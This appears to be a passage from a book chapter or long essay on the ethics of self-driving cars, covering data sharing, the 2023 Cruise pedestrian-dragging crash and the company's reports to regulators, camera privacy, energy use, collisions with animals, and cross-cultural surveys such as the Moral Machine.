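A common technical standard lets cars of different makes read one another's messages, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to send them. A legal mandate does, and it also overcomes the problem that the system is of little use while few cars have it. If a tenth of all cars can exchange warnings, both cars in a random encounter can do so only 1 per cent of the time. At half of all cars the figure is 25 per cent, and at nine-tenths it is 81 per cent. In 2017 the US government proposed making new cars broadcast their position and speed, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. Even that rule would not have required car A to send a warning about the child.

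The benefit on real roads is hard to measure, because few cars exchange such messages and a crash that a warning prevents leaves no record. Simulations and calculations like the one above show what a prompt, accurate warning could achieve, but not how often a car would get one. The benefit would shrink if cars treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the road was clear and drove faster.

If a car receives data but never sends any, its design takes into account the safety of its own occupants but not the safety of people in front of other cars.

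### The argument for publishing test data

Crash and test records help people more slowly than a warning does, by showing regulators and other companies what went wrong. Goedicke and colleagues argue that companies owe the public some of this data in return for using its roads. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing self-driving cars on public roads is research that exposes people to risk. An engineer at Uber's self-driving unit likened its cars to "a science experiment".
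2. Such research should meet the ethical standards for research on human beings. The US rules on this don't legally bind most car companies, because they apply to federally funded work, but they express widely accepted norms.
3. Those standards require respect for persons, which normally means informed consent. Nobody can get consent from every pedestrian a car might meet. Emergency medicine has the same problem with unconscious patients, and there researchers consult the community and publish their results instead. Public authorities can approve road tests on residents' behalf, but only if they know the facts.
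4. The standards also require beneficence, which means keeping harm low and benefits high. A company that keeps quiet about a dangerous situation leaves its rivals to discover it for themselves, at the public's risk.
5. Finally, they require justice in who bears the burdens and who benefits. During testing the public bears risk while the companies gain knowledge, and publication returns some of that knowledge to the public.

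Goedicke and colleagues conclude that companies should share data in proportion to its public benefit:

| Situation | What the company would share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | How the car interacts with other road users, and basic information about its surroundings | Almost immediately |
| A safety driver takes over | Enough detail for other companies to recreate the scene and test their own software | Within one to two weeks |
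| Collision | As much as possible, so that others can reconstruct the crash and its causes | Within one to two weeks |

One proposal would put a third party in charge of the data and let it decide who sees what. American aviation already works this way, with the non-profit MITRE managing a shared safety database.

The third premise is the weakest. A pedestrian who objects to the tests will still meet the cars, however much the company publishes, and Goedicke and colleagues admit that disclosure is an imperfect substitute for consent. The fifth depends on how safe the cars are. If Waymo's cars really have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, people near them are probably safer, which makes it harder to say that those people bear a burden for the company's benefit. The fourth is the strongest because it applies even to a very safe fleet. A newer company's cars may soon make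 a mistake that Waymo's made two years ago.

The premises also support sharing data with different audiences. Respect for persons is a reason to inform the authorities that approve the tests, and beneficence is a reason to inform rivals. Only justice clearly requires publishing the data for everyone. The argument therefore supports having a third party give different people different levels of access more than it supports putting everything online.

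Goedicke and colleagues compared the rules in four places and found that they varied greatly. Singapore required companies to fit a recorder that stored data in a government-approved format. Sweden let companies decide what was relevant and gave them a year to report an incident. California published companies' written accounts of collisions and of occasions when a safety driver took over, but in many of these Waymo wrote only "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances". Massachusetts received similarly vague reports. The cars had recorded these moments in great detail, so the companies could have said far more than the rules required.

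### Privacy, trade secrets and the law

Trip records can expose people's private lives, for example by showing that someone travelled to a domestic violence shelter. Uber sued Los Angeles in 2019 over a requirement to share trip data from scooters and bicycles, and Airbnb persuaded a court that New York's demand for data about its hosts was an unreasonable search. Goedicke and colleagues reply that a rule limited to failures and near misses would not require names, starting points or destinations. This is a good defence of sharing crash data, but not of the first row of their table, which requires a constant flow of data from ordinary driving. For that data, they would have to rely on totals, such as the number of pedestrians on a street, and lose much of the detail that researchers want.

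Companies also regard their data as a trade secret. According to Goedicke and colleagues, American trade secret law does not prevent a government from requiring disclosure. A company could still make a constitutional argument, because the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property, and the government must pay for property it takes. In such cases, courts consider the rule's economic impact, whether it upsets expectations the owner relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action. Goedicke and colleagues think all three factors favour disclosure, because the data would reveal no algorithms, the companies knew they were entering a heavily regulated industry, and the rule would prevent harm. They concede that a demand for records of past incidents would be harder to defend than one limited to future incidents.

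They also consider a case in which a court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies disclose ingredients. They argue that the case is different because cigarettes were already legal to sell, while testing a self-driving car requires permission, so the state can ask for safety data in return. The reasoning is plausible, but it comes from advocates of disclosure.

Even if the law permits mandatory sharing, the companies that test most would give away more data than they received, which could discourage testing. That is a reason to start with collision data, because each company's lessons from collisions could save lives and no company has a good claim to profit from keeping them secret.

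### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. She had entered a crosswalk against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her first, which threw her into the Cruise car's path, and then fled. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

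| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, then stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Impact, which the software mistakes for a side collision |
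| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | up to 7.7 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop |

The car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but its software took about half a second longer. Earlier, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but had not accounted for that possibility. The car had also sped up while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car got there.

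Cruise had designed the car to move out of traffic after a collision. This is sensible if the car has only scraped another vehicle, because it clears the road and makes a second crash less likely. But the software had braked in case the object ahead was a pedestrian or cyclist, and the car moved off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen this design in response to criticism of its cars for stalling and blocking streets.

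As at Tempe, both errors and design priorities contributed. The software misread the impact and a mapping error helped to set off the manoeuvre, but the design also put clearing the lane ahead of making sure that nobody was under the car. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. If 15 drivers had each waited a minute, the total delay would have been 15 minutes, which is worth accepting to check on someone the car might have run over.

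### What Cruise told officials

The manoeuvre was part of the car's implemented ethics. What Cruise said about it belongs to its makers' ethics. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated this for the company, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. They intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask about anything that concerned them. The results varied by audience:

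| Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | The full video on 3 October, with a discussion of the dragging |
| NHTSA, the federal safety regulator | A video call in which the dragging did not play and nobody mentioned it; a copy of the full video later that day |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | A meeting with connection problems in which nobody mentioned the dragging; the full video in mid-October |
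| The media | A clip that left out the dragging |

NHTSA's rules at the time required companies to report a crash in writing within one day of learning of it and to update the report on the tenth day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, both of Cruise's reports left out the dragging, although the form asked for a description of events after the crash. Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, more than a month after the crash.

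Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the officials. Its conclusion is hard to reconcile with an announcement ten months later, in November 2024, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says that the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise did send NHTSA the full video on the first day, which is evidence against a plan to hide the dragging from everyone, but that doesn't excuse leaving the dragging, the most important fact about the car's behaviour, out of written reports.

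On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The department accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information and said the manoeuvre showed that its cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian.

California's utilities regulator later fined Cruise the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million and required regular reports on its mileage, software changes and traffic violations for at least two years. Under the criminal settlement, Cruise paid another $500,000 and could still face prosecution if it broke the agreement within three years. These penalties total about $2.1 million, probably far less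 than the suspension cost. The chief executive resigned, Cruise cut its workforce by 24 per cent, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

A candid report on 3 October could have protected other people, though it would not have spared the woman any injury. Another company whose cars pulled over automatically after a crash would have had reason to check what those cars did when someone was trapped underneath. This supports the fourth premise of Goedicke and colleagues' argument. It also supports their demand for standard data instead of written accounts, because it is easier to leave an event out of a paragraph than out of a complete recording. But NHTSA had the recording within hours, so regulators also need enough staff to examine what companies send them.

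### Crash reports since Cruise

NHTSA has since relaxed its reporting rules, known as the Standing General Order. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report an incident, and no longer have to file a separate ten-day report, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. They also no longer have to file a report every month or report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The order's basic structure remains, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes, although there had been speculation that the new administration would repeal it.

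A longer deadline would have made little difference to Cruise, whose employees knew about the dragging before they filed the first report. Five days may even produce better reports, because companies have time to examine the car's data. Removing duplicates also makes crashes easier to count. Losing the ten-day report matters more, because that report gave companies a fixed date on which to reconsider their first account, although Cruise wasted that opportunity. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the amendment for doing little about companies that report too few crashes. A company that leaves out a crash can look safer than one that reports everything, so the regulator needs a way to check the reports, such as comparing them with police and insurance records.

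### Footage of the street

A robotaxi's cameras also record people who have nothing to do with a crash. Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026) reports 29 cameras on one of Waymo's cars. If 4,000 such cars each drove ten hours a day, the fleet would observe 40,000 hours of street life daily, from many angles. A car needs to detect pedestrians to avoid them, but it doesn't need to keep the images for long. How long to store them is a choice that affects people outside the car, as is how much room the car leaves for a cyclist.

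In January 2026, a burglar used a Waymo to get away from a yoga studio in San Francisco. The police still had no suspect about six months later, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026). The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that, according to Phoenix police records, most hit-and-runs involving Waymo's cars go unsolved and officers have repeatedly asked the company for video they never received. Waymo told the paper that it generally requires a warrant or court order for privacy reasons. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has since said that the company considers only formal legal requests and reviews the scope of each, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026).

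This policy protects everyone the cameras record, but it hurts crime victims whose cases stall. It is a reasonable default because requests differ so much. Thirty seconds of video from a car that somebody has just hit exposes very few people, while all the footage from every Waymo that passed a protest would expose thousands. A warrant also leaves a judge, rather than a company employee, to decide which requests are fair. When the police know the car, the place and the minute, a formal request should be a small obstacle, and Waymo could reduce the harm to victims by answering quickly.

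Waymo does contact the police on its own initiative when the concern is inside the car. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo car. According to the police, Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and alerted them. *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026) reports that two months later, another alert from the company led police to two juveniles with a loaded rifle. The case for reporting a loaded rifle without waiting for a judge is good, because somebody may be in immediate danger. The case is weaker for underage drinking, and passengers can't tell in advance what the company will report. A published list of what triggers a report would at least let them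 know.

Insurers and journalists also want footage, and the company has its own interest in what they see. On the night of the Cruise crash, before the company's managers knew about the dragging, one of them complained about being afraid to release "an exonerating video". Cruise then showed reporters the Nissan hitting the woman, but didn't show them the rest even after it had the full recording. A company should apply the same privacy rule to footage of people whether the footage makes the company look good or bad.

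European law puts firmer limits on this kind of discretion. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, as Goedicke and colleagues summarise it, a company needs a legal basis for handling data about identifiable people. It must collect only what its stated purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. Since a robotaxi can't ask every passer-by for consent, its operator would need another basis, such as a legitimate interest in driving safely. That basis would not automatically allow the operator to give the pictures to an insurer. People also have a right to obtain data about themselves and give it to somebody else. Goedicke and colleagues suggest that local governments could exercise this right for residents, because nobody can trace everyone in the footage. But the right belongs to individuals, and some would not want the city to have the pictures.

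Under the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, people who use connected products, including cars, can obtain the data those products generate and have it sent to a third party such as a repairer or insurer. A car's owner can, for example, get records of speed and braking that the manufacturer once kept to itself. The act does not override privacy rules, so the owner would need a separate legal basis to pass on video of a stranger crossing the road.

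## Energy, emissions and animals

How a car drives also affects people far from the road. Burning petrol in an engine, or coal and gas in a power station, warms the climate for everyone, and the fumes harm people who live nearby. In *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021) include sustainability among the practical ethical issues that they think the trolley problem has obscured. Software affects energy use through the car's speed, acceleration, route and idling, and what it does between passengers.

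### Eight minutes on the motorway

At motorway speeds, much of a car's energy goes into pushing air aside. The energy needed per kilometre to overcome this drag grows with the square of the speed, so a car doing 130 kilometres an hour needs about 40 per cent more energy for drag than one doing 110. Over 100 kilometres, the faster car arrives about eight minutes sooner.

For a typical electric car, the faster trip takes about 3.7 extra kilowatt-hours. Total consumption rises by roughly a quarter rather than 40 per cent, because tyre resistance hardly changes with speed. *Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2022) puts the world average for electricity at 471 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so saving the eight minutes emits about 1.7 kilograms more. A car using a cost function with weights on time and energy would choose the higher speed if a minute counted for more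 than about 0.44 kilowatt-hours.

The extra carbon dioxide emitted to save the passengers eight minutes harms everyone. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 worth of damage, the extra 1.7 kilograms does about 35 cents' worth, which many passengers would gladly pay to arrive sooner. A carbon tax would charge them for the damage and let them choose their speed, but it would not slow many of them down. If emissions have to fall by a fixed amount, whatever people are willing to pay, then a lower speed limit or a cap on emissions is needed.

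Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI4People* that no technology or policy can maximise everyone's rights at once, so legislators should decide which come first. Until they do, manufacturers have a good deal of influence, because many people never change default settings. The company sets a robotaxi's speed, and it can sell more rides if each one takes less time.

### Coasting to a red light

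In towns, cars waste energy mainly by stopping and starting. Eco-driving means adjusting speed to avoid this. Suppose a car is 200 metres from a red light that will turn green in 20 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, it arrives about six seconds too early and has to stop. At 36, it arrives as the light changes and doesn't have to accelerate from a standstill.

Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, estimated what this could save across whole cities. The journal *Transportation Research Part C* accepted their study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2025. They simulated a million traffic scenarios at about 6,000 signalled intersections in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco, with different weather, seasons, vehicles and amounts of traffic. The Intelligent Driver Model, described earlier,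 controlled the human-driven cars. Reinforcement learning produced the eco-driving, and the cars could receive the timing of the lights by radio. The aim was to minimise

J = total emissions + α · total travel time

where α sets how much carbon a second of travel is worth. The researchers also imposed three limits. Eco-driving could not reduce the number of vehicles getting through an intersection, lengthen the average wait at the one before it, or overfill the road to the one after it. Wherever it broke a limit, they went back to ordinary driving and counted no saving.

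With every car eco-driving, carbon emissions at the intersections fell by 11 to 22 per cent, depending on the city. With only a tenth of cars eco-driving, the reduction was 25 to 50 per cent as large. MIT quotes Cathy Wu, one of the researchers, explaining that when an automated car slows on its way to a light, the conventional cars behind it have to slow down too. About 70 per cent of the reduction came from a fifth of the intersections, but the intersections in that fifth changed as more cars took part. A city that fitted transmitters only where they helped most at first might later find many of them in the wrong places.

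The national estimates are much weaker than the city ones. Jayawardana and colleagues calculate that eco-driving could cut total US carbon emissions by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent, and MIT's *Eco-driving measures could significantly reduce vehicle emissions* (2025) repeats a related estimate that unproductive idling could cause up to 15 per cent of emissions from land transport. Both estimates assume that 52 per cent of American driving happens at signalled intersections. The researchers got that figure by counting every mile on the country's arterial and collector roads, including rural roads that may run for miles without a traffic light, so the true share must be much lower. The city estimates of 11 to 22 per cent savings don't depend on this assumption, but they come from a simulation, and Jayawardana and colleagues warn that real drivers may find eco-driving counterintuitive and react to it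 in unexpected ways.

Some drivers lose time even when traffic as a whole flows as well as before. In the example above, a driver behind the coasting car who wants to turn off after 150 metres needs 15 seconds to get there instead of 11. The researchers' limits apply to averages and totals, so they would allow this. Four seconds is a short delay in exchange for cleaner air, but the delayed driver did not choose to eco-drive and may be held up at every light. A courtesy penalty like the one Sun and colleagues proposed would count those seconds, and the designers would then have to decide how many grams of carbon saved would justify them.

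### Quiet streets

A route with fewer stops can also save energy, but it may run past people's homes. Suppose that taking a residential street lets each car avoid several lights and save 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which cuts emissions by about 47 grams of carbon dioxide. A thousand cars a day would save 47 kilograms, worth $9.40 if avoiding a tonne is valued at $200. If 50 households live on the street, that is about 19 cents per household per day. Most people would want far more than that to put up with a thousand extra cars a day, so on these numbers the low-emission route does more harm than good.

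A routing program that counts only time and energy will take a shortcut through a residential street if it is faster and uses less energy, because the formula leaves out noise and the danger to children. Human drivers with navigation apps do the same, but a company can send its whole fleet down a street with one software update. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who has worked with Waymo and Nissan, says that routing decisions "become ethical when you think about whose interests are you serving" (Berk, 2024, *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*). A company that avoided residential streets voluntarily would lose time to rivals that didn't, but a city can easily protect residents by marking the streets that through traffic should avoid and requiring every fleet to follow the same map.

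### Driving with nobody on board

Empty driving burdens the same streets and serves no one unless the car is on its way to a passenger. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed the monthly totals that Waymo reported to California's utilities regulator from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars drove 86 million miles, with a passenger on board for 53.6 per cent of them. That share rose from 36 per cent at the start and levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8 over the whole period.

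In the latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter, according to Hubbard. Miles driven before a ride was assigned rose by half, while the number of rides fell by 3 per cent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been used to prepare for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. The average ride that quarter was 4.25 miles long, and the cars drove about 3.9 empty miles per ride. Somebody who takes a robotaxi instead of driving their own car therefore adds nearly twice as much traffic.

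Replacing an Uber ride with a self-driving taxi ride makes little difference to empty driving, because older research found that Uber and Lyft cars also do more than 40 per cent of their driving without a passenger. But a company that controls its whole fleet should be able to keep empty driving lower than thousands of independent drivers can. Smith (2026), in *Why, Robot*, quotes the transport writer David Zipper, who had heard from people in the industry that empty driving would fall to very low levels. She also cites local reports of cars circling neighbourhoods in San Francisco and Atlanta.

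One way to reduce the distance robotaxis drive is to let them park. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) describes a simulation by researchers at two University of California campuses, in which 1,700 robotaxis served 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. The cars drove 564,650 kilometres a day, or 8.3 kilometres per trip, when they could not wait at the kerb, and less when they could. Kucera (2026), in *Op-Ed*, objects that residents pay for the kerb and that one of the world's most valuable companies should not get it for free.

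Kucera is right that kerb space has a price, but charging robotaxis only for parking could make traffic worse. A car circling at 25 kilometres an hour uses about 5 kilowatt-hours in an hour, which costs $1.95 at 39 cents per kilowatt-hour. If parking cost $4 an hour, a company might save money by keeping the car moving, depending on how much it spends on wear. A city that charges robotaxis for parking should therefore charge them more for driving around empty than for parking.

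### The computer's share

The sensors and computers that drive the car also need electricity, and estimates of how much differ widely, partly because some are old. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives more than 1,000 watts, or almost 2,000 with a backup system. InsideEVs' *Autonomous Driving Tech Is Power-Hungry. Can Modern EVs Really Handle It?* reports 1,500 to 3,000 watts for Cruise's early cars, about 1,000 for Waymo's current ones, and an industry target of 500. In *From Smarter to Hungrier*, Peltonen (2026) measured a lidar, a stereo camera, two thermal cameras and a computer in a laboratory, which together drew 85 to 108 watts. But the computer was only recording data, not driving, and Peltonen notes that independent measurements of complete systems are lacking.

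Speed explains much of the remaining disagreement. A computer uses the same power at any speed, so its energy use per kilometre is that power divided by the car's speed. At 100 kilometres an hour, 1,000 watts adds 1 kilowatt-hour per 100 kilometres to the 20 or so that the car already uses, which is the 5 per cent increase Peltonen gives. At 20 kilometres an hour, in city traffic, it adds 5 kilowatt-hours, or 25 per cent. *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025) assumes that computing and sensing take half the battery of a Chevrolet Bolt, the model Cruise used. That would be about right for 3,000 watts in slow traffic but is far too high for Waymo's cars today.

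By the same arithmetic, a car with a 1,000-watt computer and the drag used in the motorway example uses the least energy per kilometre at about 40 kilometres an hour. Below that speed, the computer's extra running time uses more energy than the lower drag saves. Slowing to 20 past a school therefore doesn't save electricity, though there are other good reasons to do it.

Sudhakar and colleagues calculated that if self-driving cars became universal, the computers in one billion of them, each drawing 840 watts for an hour a day, would emit as much carbon as all the world's data centres did in 2018. That comparison is out of date, because data centres have grown enormously since then. InsideEVs counts fewer than 7,000 robotaxis in the United States and China. If each ran a 1,000-watt system for 20 hours a day, they would use about 51 gigawatt-hours a year, compared with more than 300,000 for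 the billion cars. Sudhakar and colleagues were warning about growth. They found that hardware efficiency was doubling every 2.8 years, but in their scenario of rapid adoption it would have to double every 1.1 years to keep emissions in 2050 at the 2018 data-centre level.

Engineers can save power by having the car process less sensor data. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025) describes a system that uses less energy while keeping perception at a set level of accuracy, and its tests include how much the vehicle behind has to slow down. Processing less data is sensible on an empty motorway, but in a street full of pedestrians it would save the company only a little electricity and might make people harder to detect. Running a 1,000-watt system emits about half a kilogram of carbon dioxide an hour at the world average for electricity, while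 driving at 130 km/h instead of 110 adds more than two kilograms an hour. Slowing down on the motorway is therefore a much better way to cut emissions than reducing the car's perception in town.

### Braking for a dog

Animals can suffer from a car's decisions, but they cannot vote, take legal action or learn traffic rules. A good test of whose interests a car's software is designed to protect is therefore whether it protects animals when no person benefits.

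Suppose a dog runs out and will die unless the car brakes hard. If nobody is following, braking delays the passengers by a few seconds and jolts them, and any real concern for the dog justifies it. If a car is two seconds behind, there might be a 5 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the worst harm a person can suffer. Multiplying the chance by the harm gives a risk to people of 0.005. If a motorcyclist is only one second behind, the chance might be 50 per cent and the harm 0.4, for a risk of 0.2. A planner that gives the dog's death a weight of 0.01 on the same scale brakes in front of the car but not in front of the motorcyclist.

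A strict ranking of people above animals gives a different answer. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that, in a conflict, cars must accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. That settles the motorcyclist's case. But if "prevents injury" includes removing any risk of injury, the car must also kill the dog to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of bruising the driver behind. The commission is very unlikely to have intended that, so even a strict ranking needs a threshold below which a risk to people no longer counts. The ranking also doesn't settle how long passengers should wait for an animal when nobody is in danger.

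A Waymo product director told Berk that the company's approach depends on the animal's size. For large animals, such as moose and deer, the company prioritizes reducing the potential for human injury. For small ones, such as chipmunks and birds, the software takes into account that braking or swerving can itself be dangerous. Both policies protect people first, but it is unclear from them what the car would do for a fox on an empty road, where stopping would be safe.

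The philosopher Peter Singer told Berk that the goal should be to minimise harm to all animals, human and nonhuman. He worries that programmers will be "speciesist", favouring humans and the animals that humans keep as companions. He would prefer that compromise to no concern for animals at all, but wants expert advice and regulation, not the market, to guide such decisions. Favouring pets is hard to justify by the animals' own interests, since a fox hit by a car presumably suffers as much as a dog of the same size. The best reason to treat them differently is the grief of the dog's owner, which is a human interest and could be counted separately in the formula.

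In the best-known case so far, a driverless Waymo killed KitKat, a cat who lived at a market on 16th Street in San Francisco, shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025. The case did not involve a choice between an animal and a person. Waymo said its car had stopped to pick up passengers and the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (Mission Local, 2025). In December, Mission Local described surveillance video in which the cat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off.

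The car was standing still, so it could have waited without endangering anyone. Most likely it had not detected the cat, which a human driver might have missed too. But how well a car can detect something beneath it is a design choice, as with the cheaper sensors that Holstein considered. That choice affects people too, since two years earlier in the same city Cruise's car had moved off with a woman underneath. Checking under the car before it pulls away would protect a crawling child as well as a cat, and would delay the passengers by a second or two.

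A week after KitKat's death, another Waymo struck a small unleashed dog, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A San Francisco supervisor called for robotaxi reform over the cat's death, which KQED found had also energised some public transport campaigners. KitKat was a pet that many people on its street knew and liked. Robotaxis have presumably hit pigeons and rats too, but nobody has called for reform because of them. Singer expects to find the same bias in the software.

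## What different societies ask of self-driving cars

People in most countries want a self-driving car to save a human before a pet, but they agree less about whether it should save a child before an old person. Drivers in different places also have different habits of giving way. Surveys, driving behavior and laws are separate kinds of evidence about what a society wants, and they can conflict. For instance, people around the world expressed a preference for saving the young in the largest survey on the subject, but German law rules out that preference.

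### The Moral Machine

That survey ran on the Moral Machine, a website that a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had suddenly failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, knowing who would die in each case. A session had 13 such dilemmas, with one to five characters on each side, and the site tested nine preferences:

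- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young people or old people
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- people of higher or lower social status
- fitter or less fit people
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

The researchers measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, this is

Δ = P(the younger group survives) − P(the older group survives)

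and it was 0.49. One group always survives and the other always dies, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors therefore saved the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time and the older group about 25.5 per cent. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

Visitors most strongly preferred saving humans, larger groups and young people. They slightly preferred saving pedestrians to saving passengers, although the Americans surveyed about buying a self-driving car had wanted one that protected its occupants.

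The order of these preferences depends partly on how the researchers built the dilemmas. In the dilemmas about age, a younger group always faced an older one, so age was an obvious basis for choosing. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues say that adding dilemmas between similar groups, and giving them equal weight, would roughly halve the measured effects of age, species, status, gender and fitness. The effect of numbers would stay the same, and the effects of obeying the law, staying on course and being a pedestrian would grow. The figure of 0.49 is therefore a good measure of what visitors chose when young people faced old people, but weaker evidence that age mattered more to them than whether a pedestrian was obeying the law.

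### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and sorted them by the similarity of their answers. Three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Where | How its preferences stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Slightly more in favour of staying on course |
| Eastern | Much of East Asia, including Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia and Pakistan | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
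| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule | Stronger preference for women, the young, the fit and people of high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

These differences are easy to exaggerate because the researchers compared the clusters using standardised scores. A country's standardised score is its result minus the average for all countries, divided by the typical spread between countries. Suppose the average preference for the young were 0.49 and the spread 0.08. A country at 0.33 would score −2, which looks extreme on a chart, but its people would still save the younger group about two-thirds of the time.

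The clusters are not arbitrary, though. They reappeared when the researchers included only visitors who had used the pictures without reading the descriptions, so language probably doesn't explain them. The further a country is culturally from the United States, the more its people's answers tended to differ from American answers, with a correlation of 0.49.

Some preferences varied with a country's circumstances. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they see rules broken more often. In more unequal countries, people favored high-status characters more strongly. A car that followed this preference would protect poor people least in the countries where they are already most disadvantaged, which is a good reason not to program cars directly from survey results.

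The clusters agreed most closely on the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for people crossing legally. Both depend on features that are among the easier ones for a car to detect. Personal background made little difference. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, age, gender, income, education, politics and religion each changed the results by less than 0.1, and none reversed a preference.

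Awad and colleagues acknowledge that visitors to their site chose to take part and may not represent their countries. They suggest that the sample resembles the internet-connected people likely to use self-driving cars first, but pedestrians who never use one have just as much at stake. As in other trolley cases, people's identities and fates were also certain in the dilemmas, which they would not be in real driving.

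### Offering people equality

The Moral Machine website gave visitors no direct way to say that a trait should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of adding one. They surveyed 2,352 people in samples chosen to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain. About half had to choose between two groups, as on the website, and the rest could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. Of those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did.

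Because "treat equally" sounds more pleasant than "kill", Bigman and Gray ran a second survey in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the trait. Of 843 Americans, 92.6 per cent wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8 per cent fitness and 84.7 per cent status, but 53.1 per cent wanted it to favour people who were obeying the law. In a third survey, 993 Americans compared a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, with one that also considered personal traits. If only one could be allowed on the road, 89.9 per cent preferred the first.

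Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. This is a strong argument against basing policy directly on forced choices, because people can have a bias and still object to a machine that acts on it.

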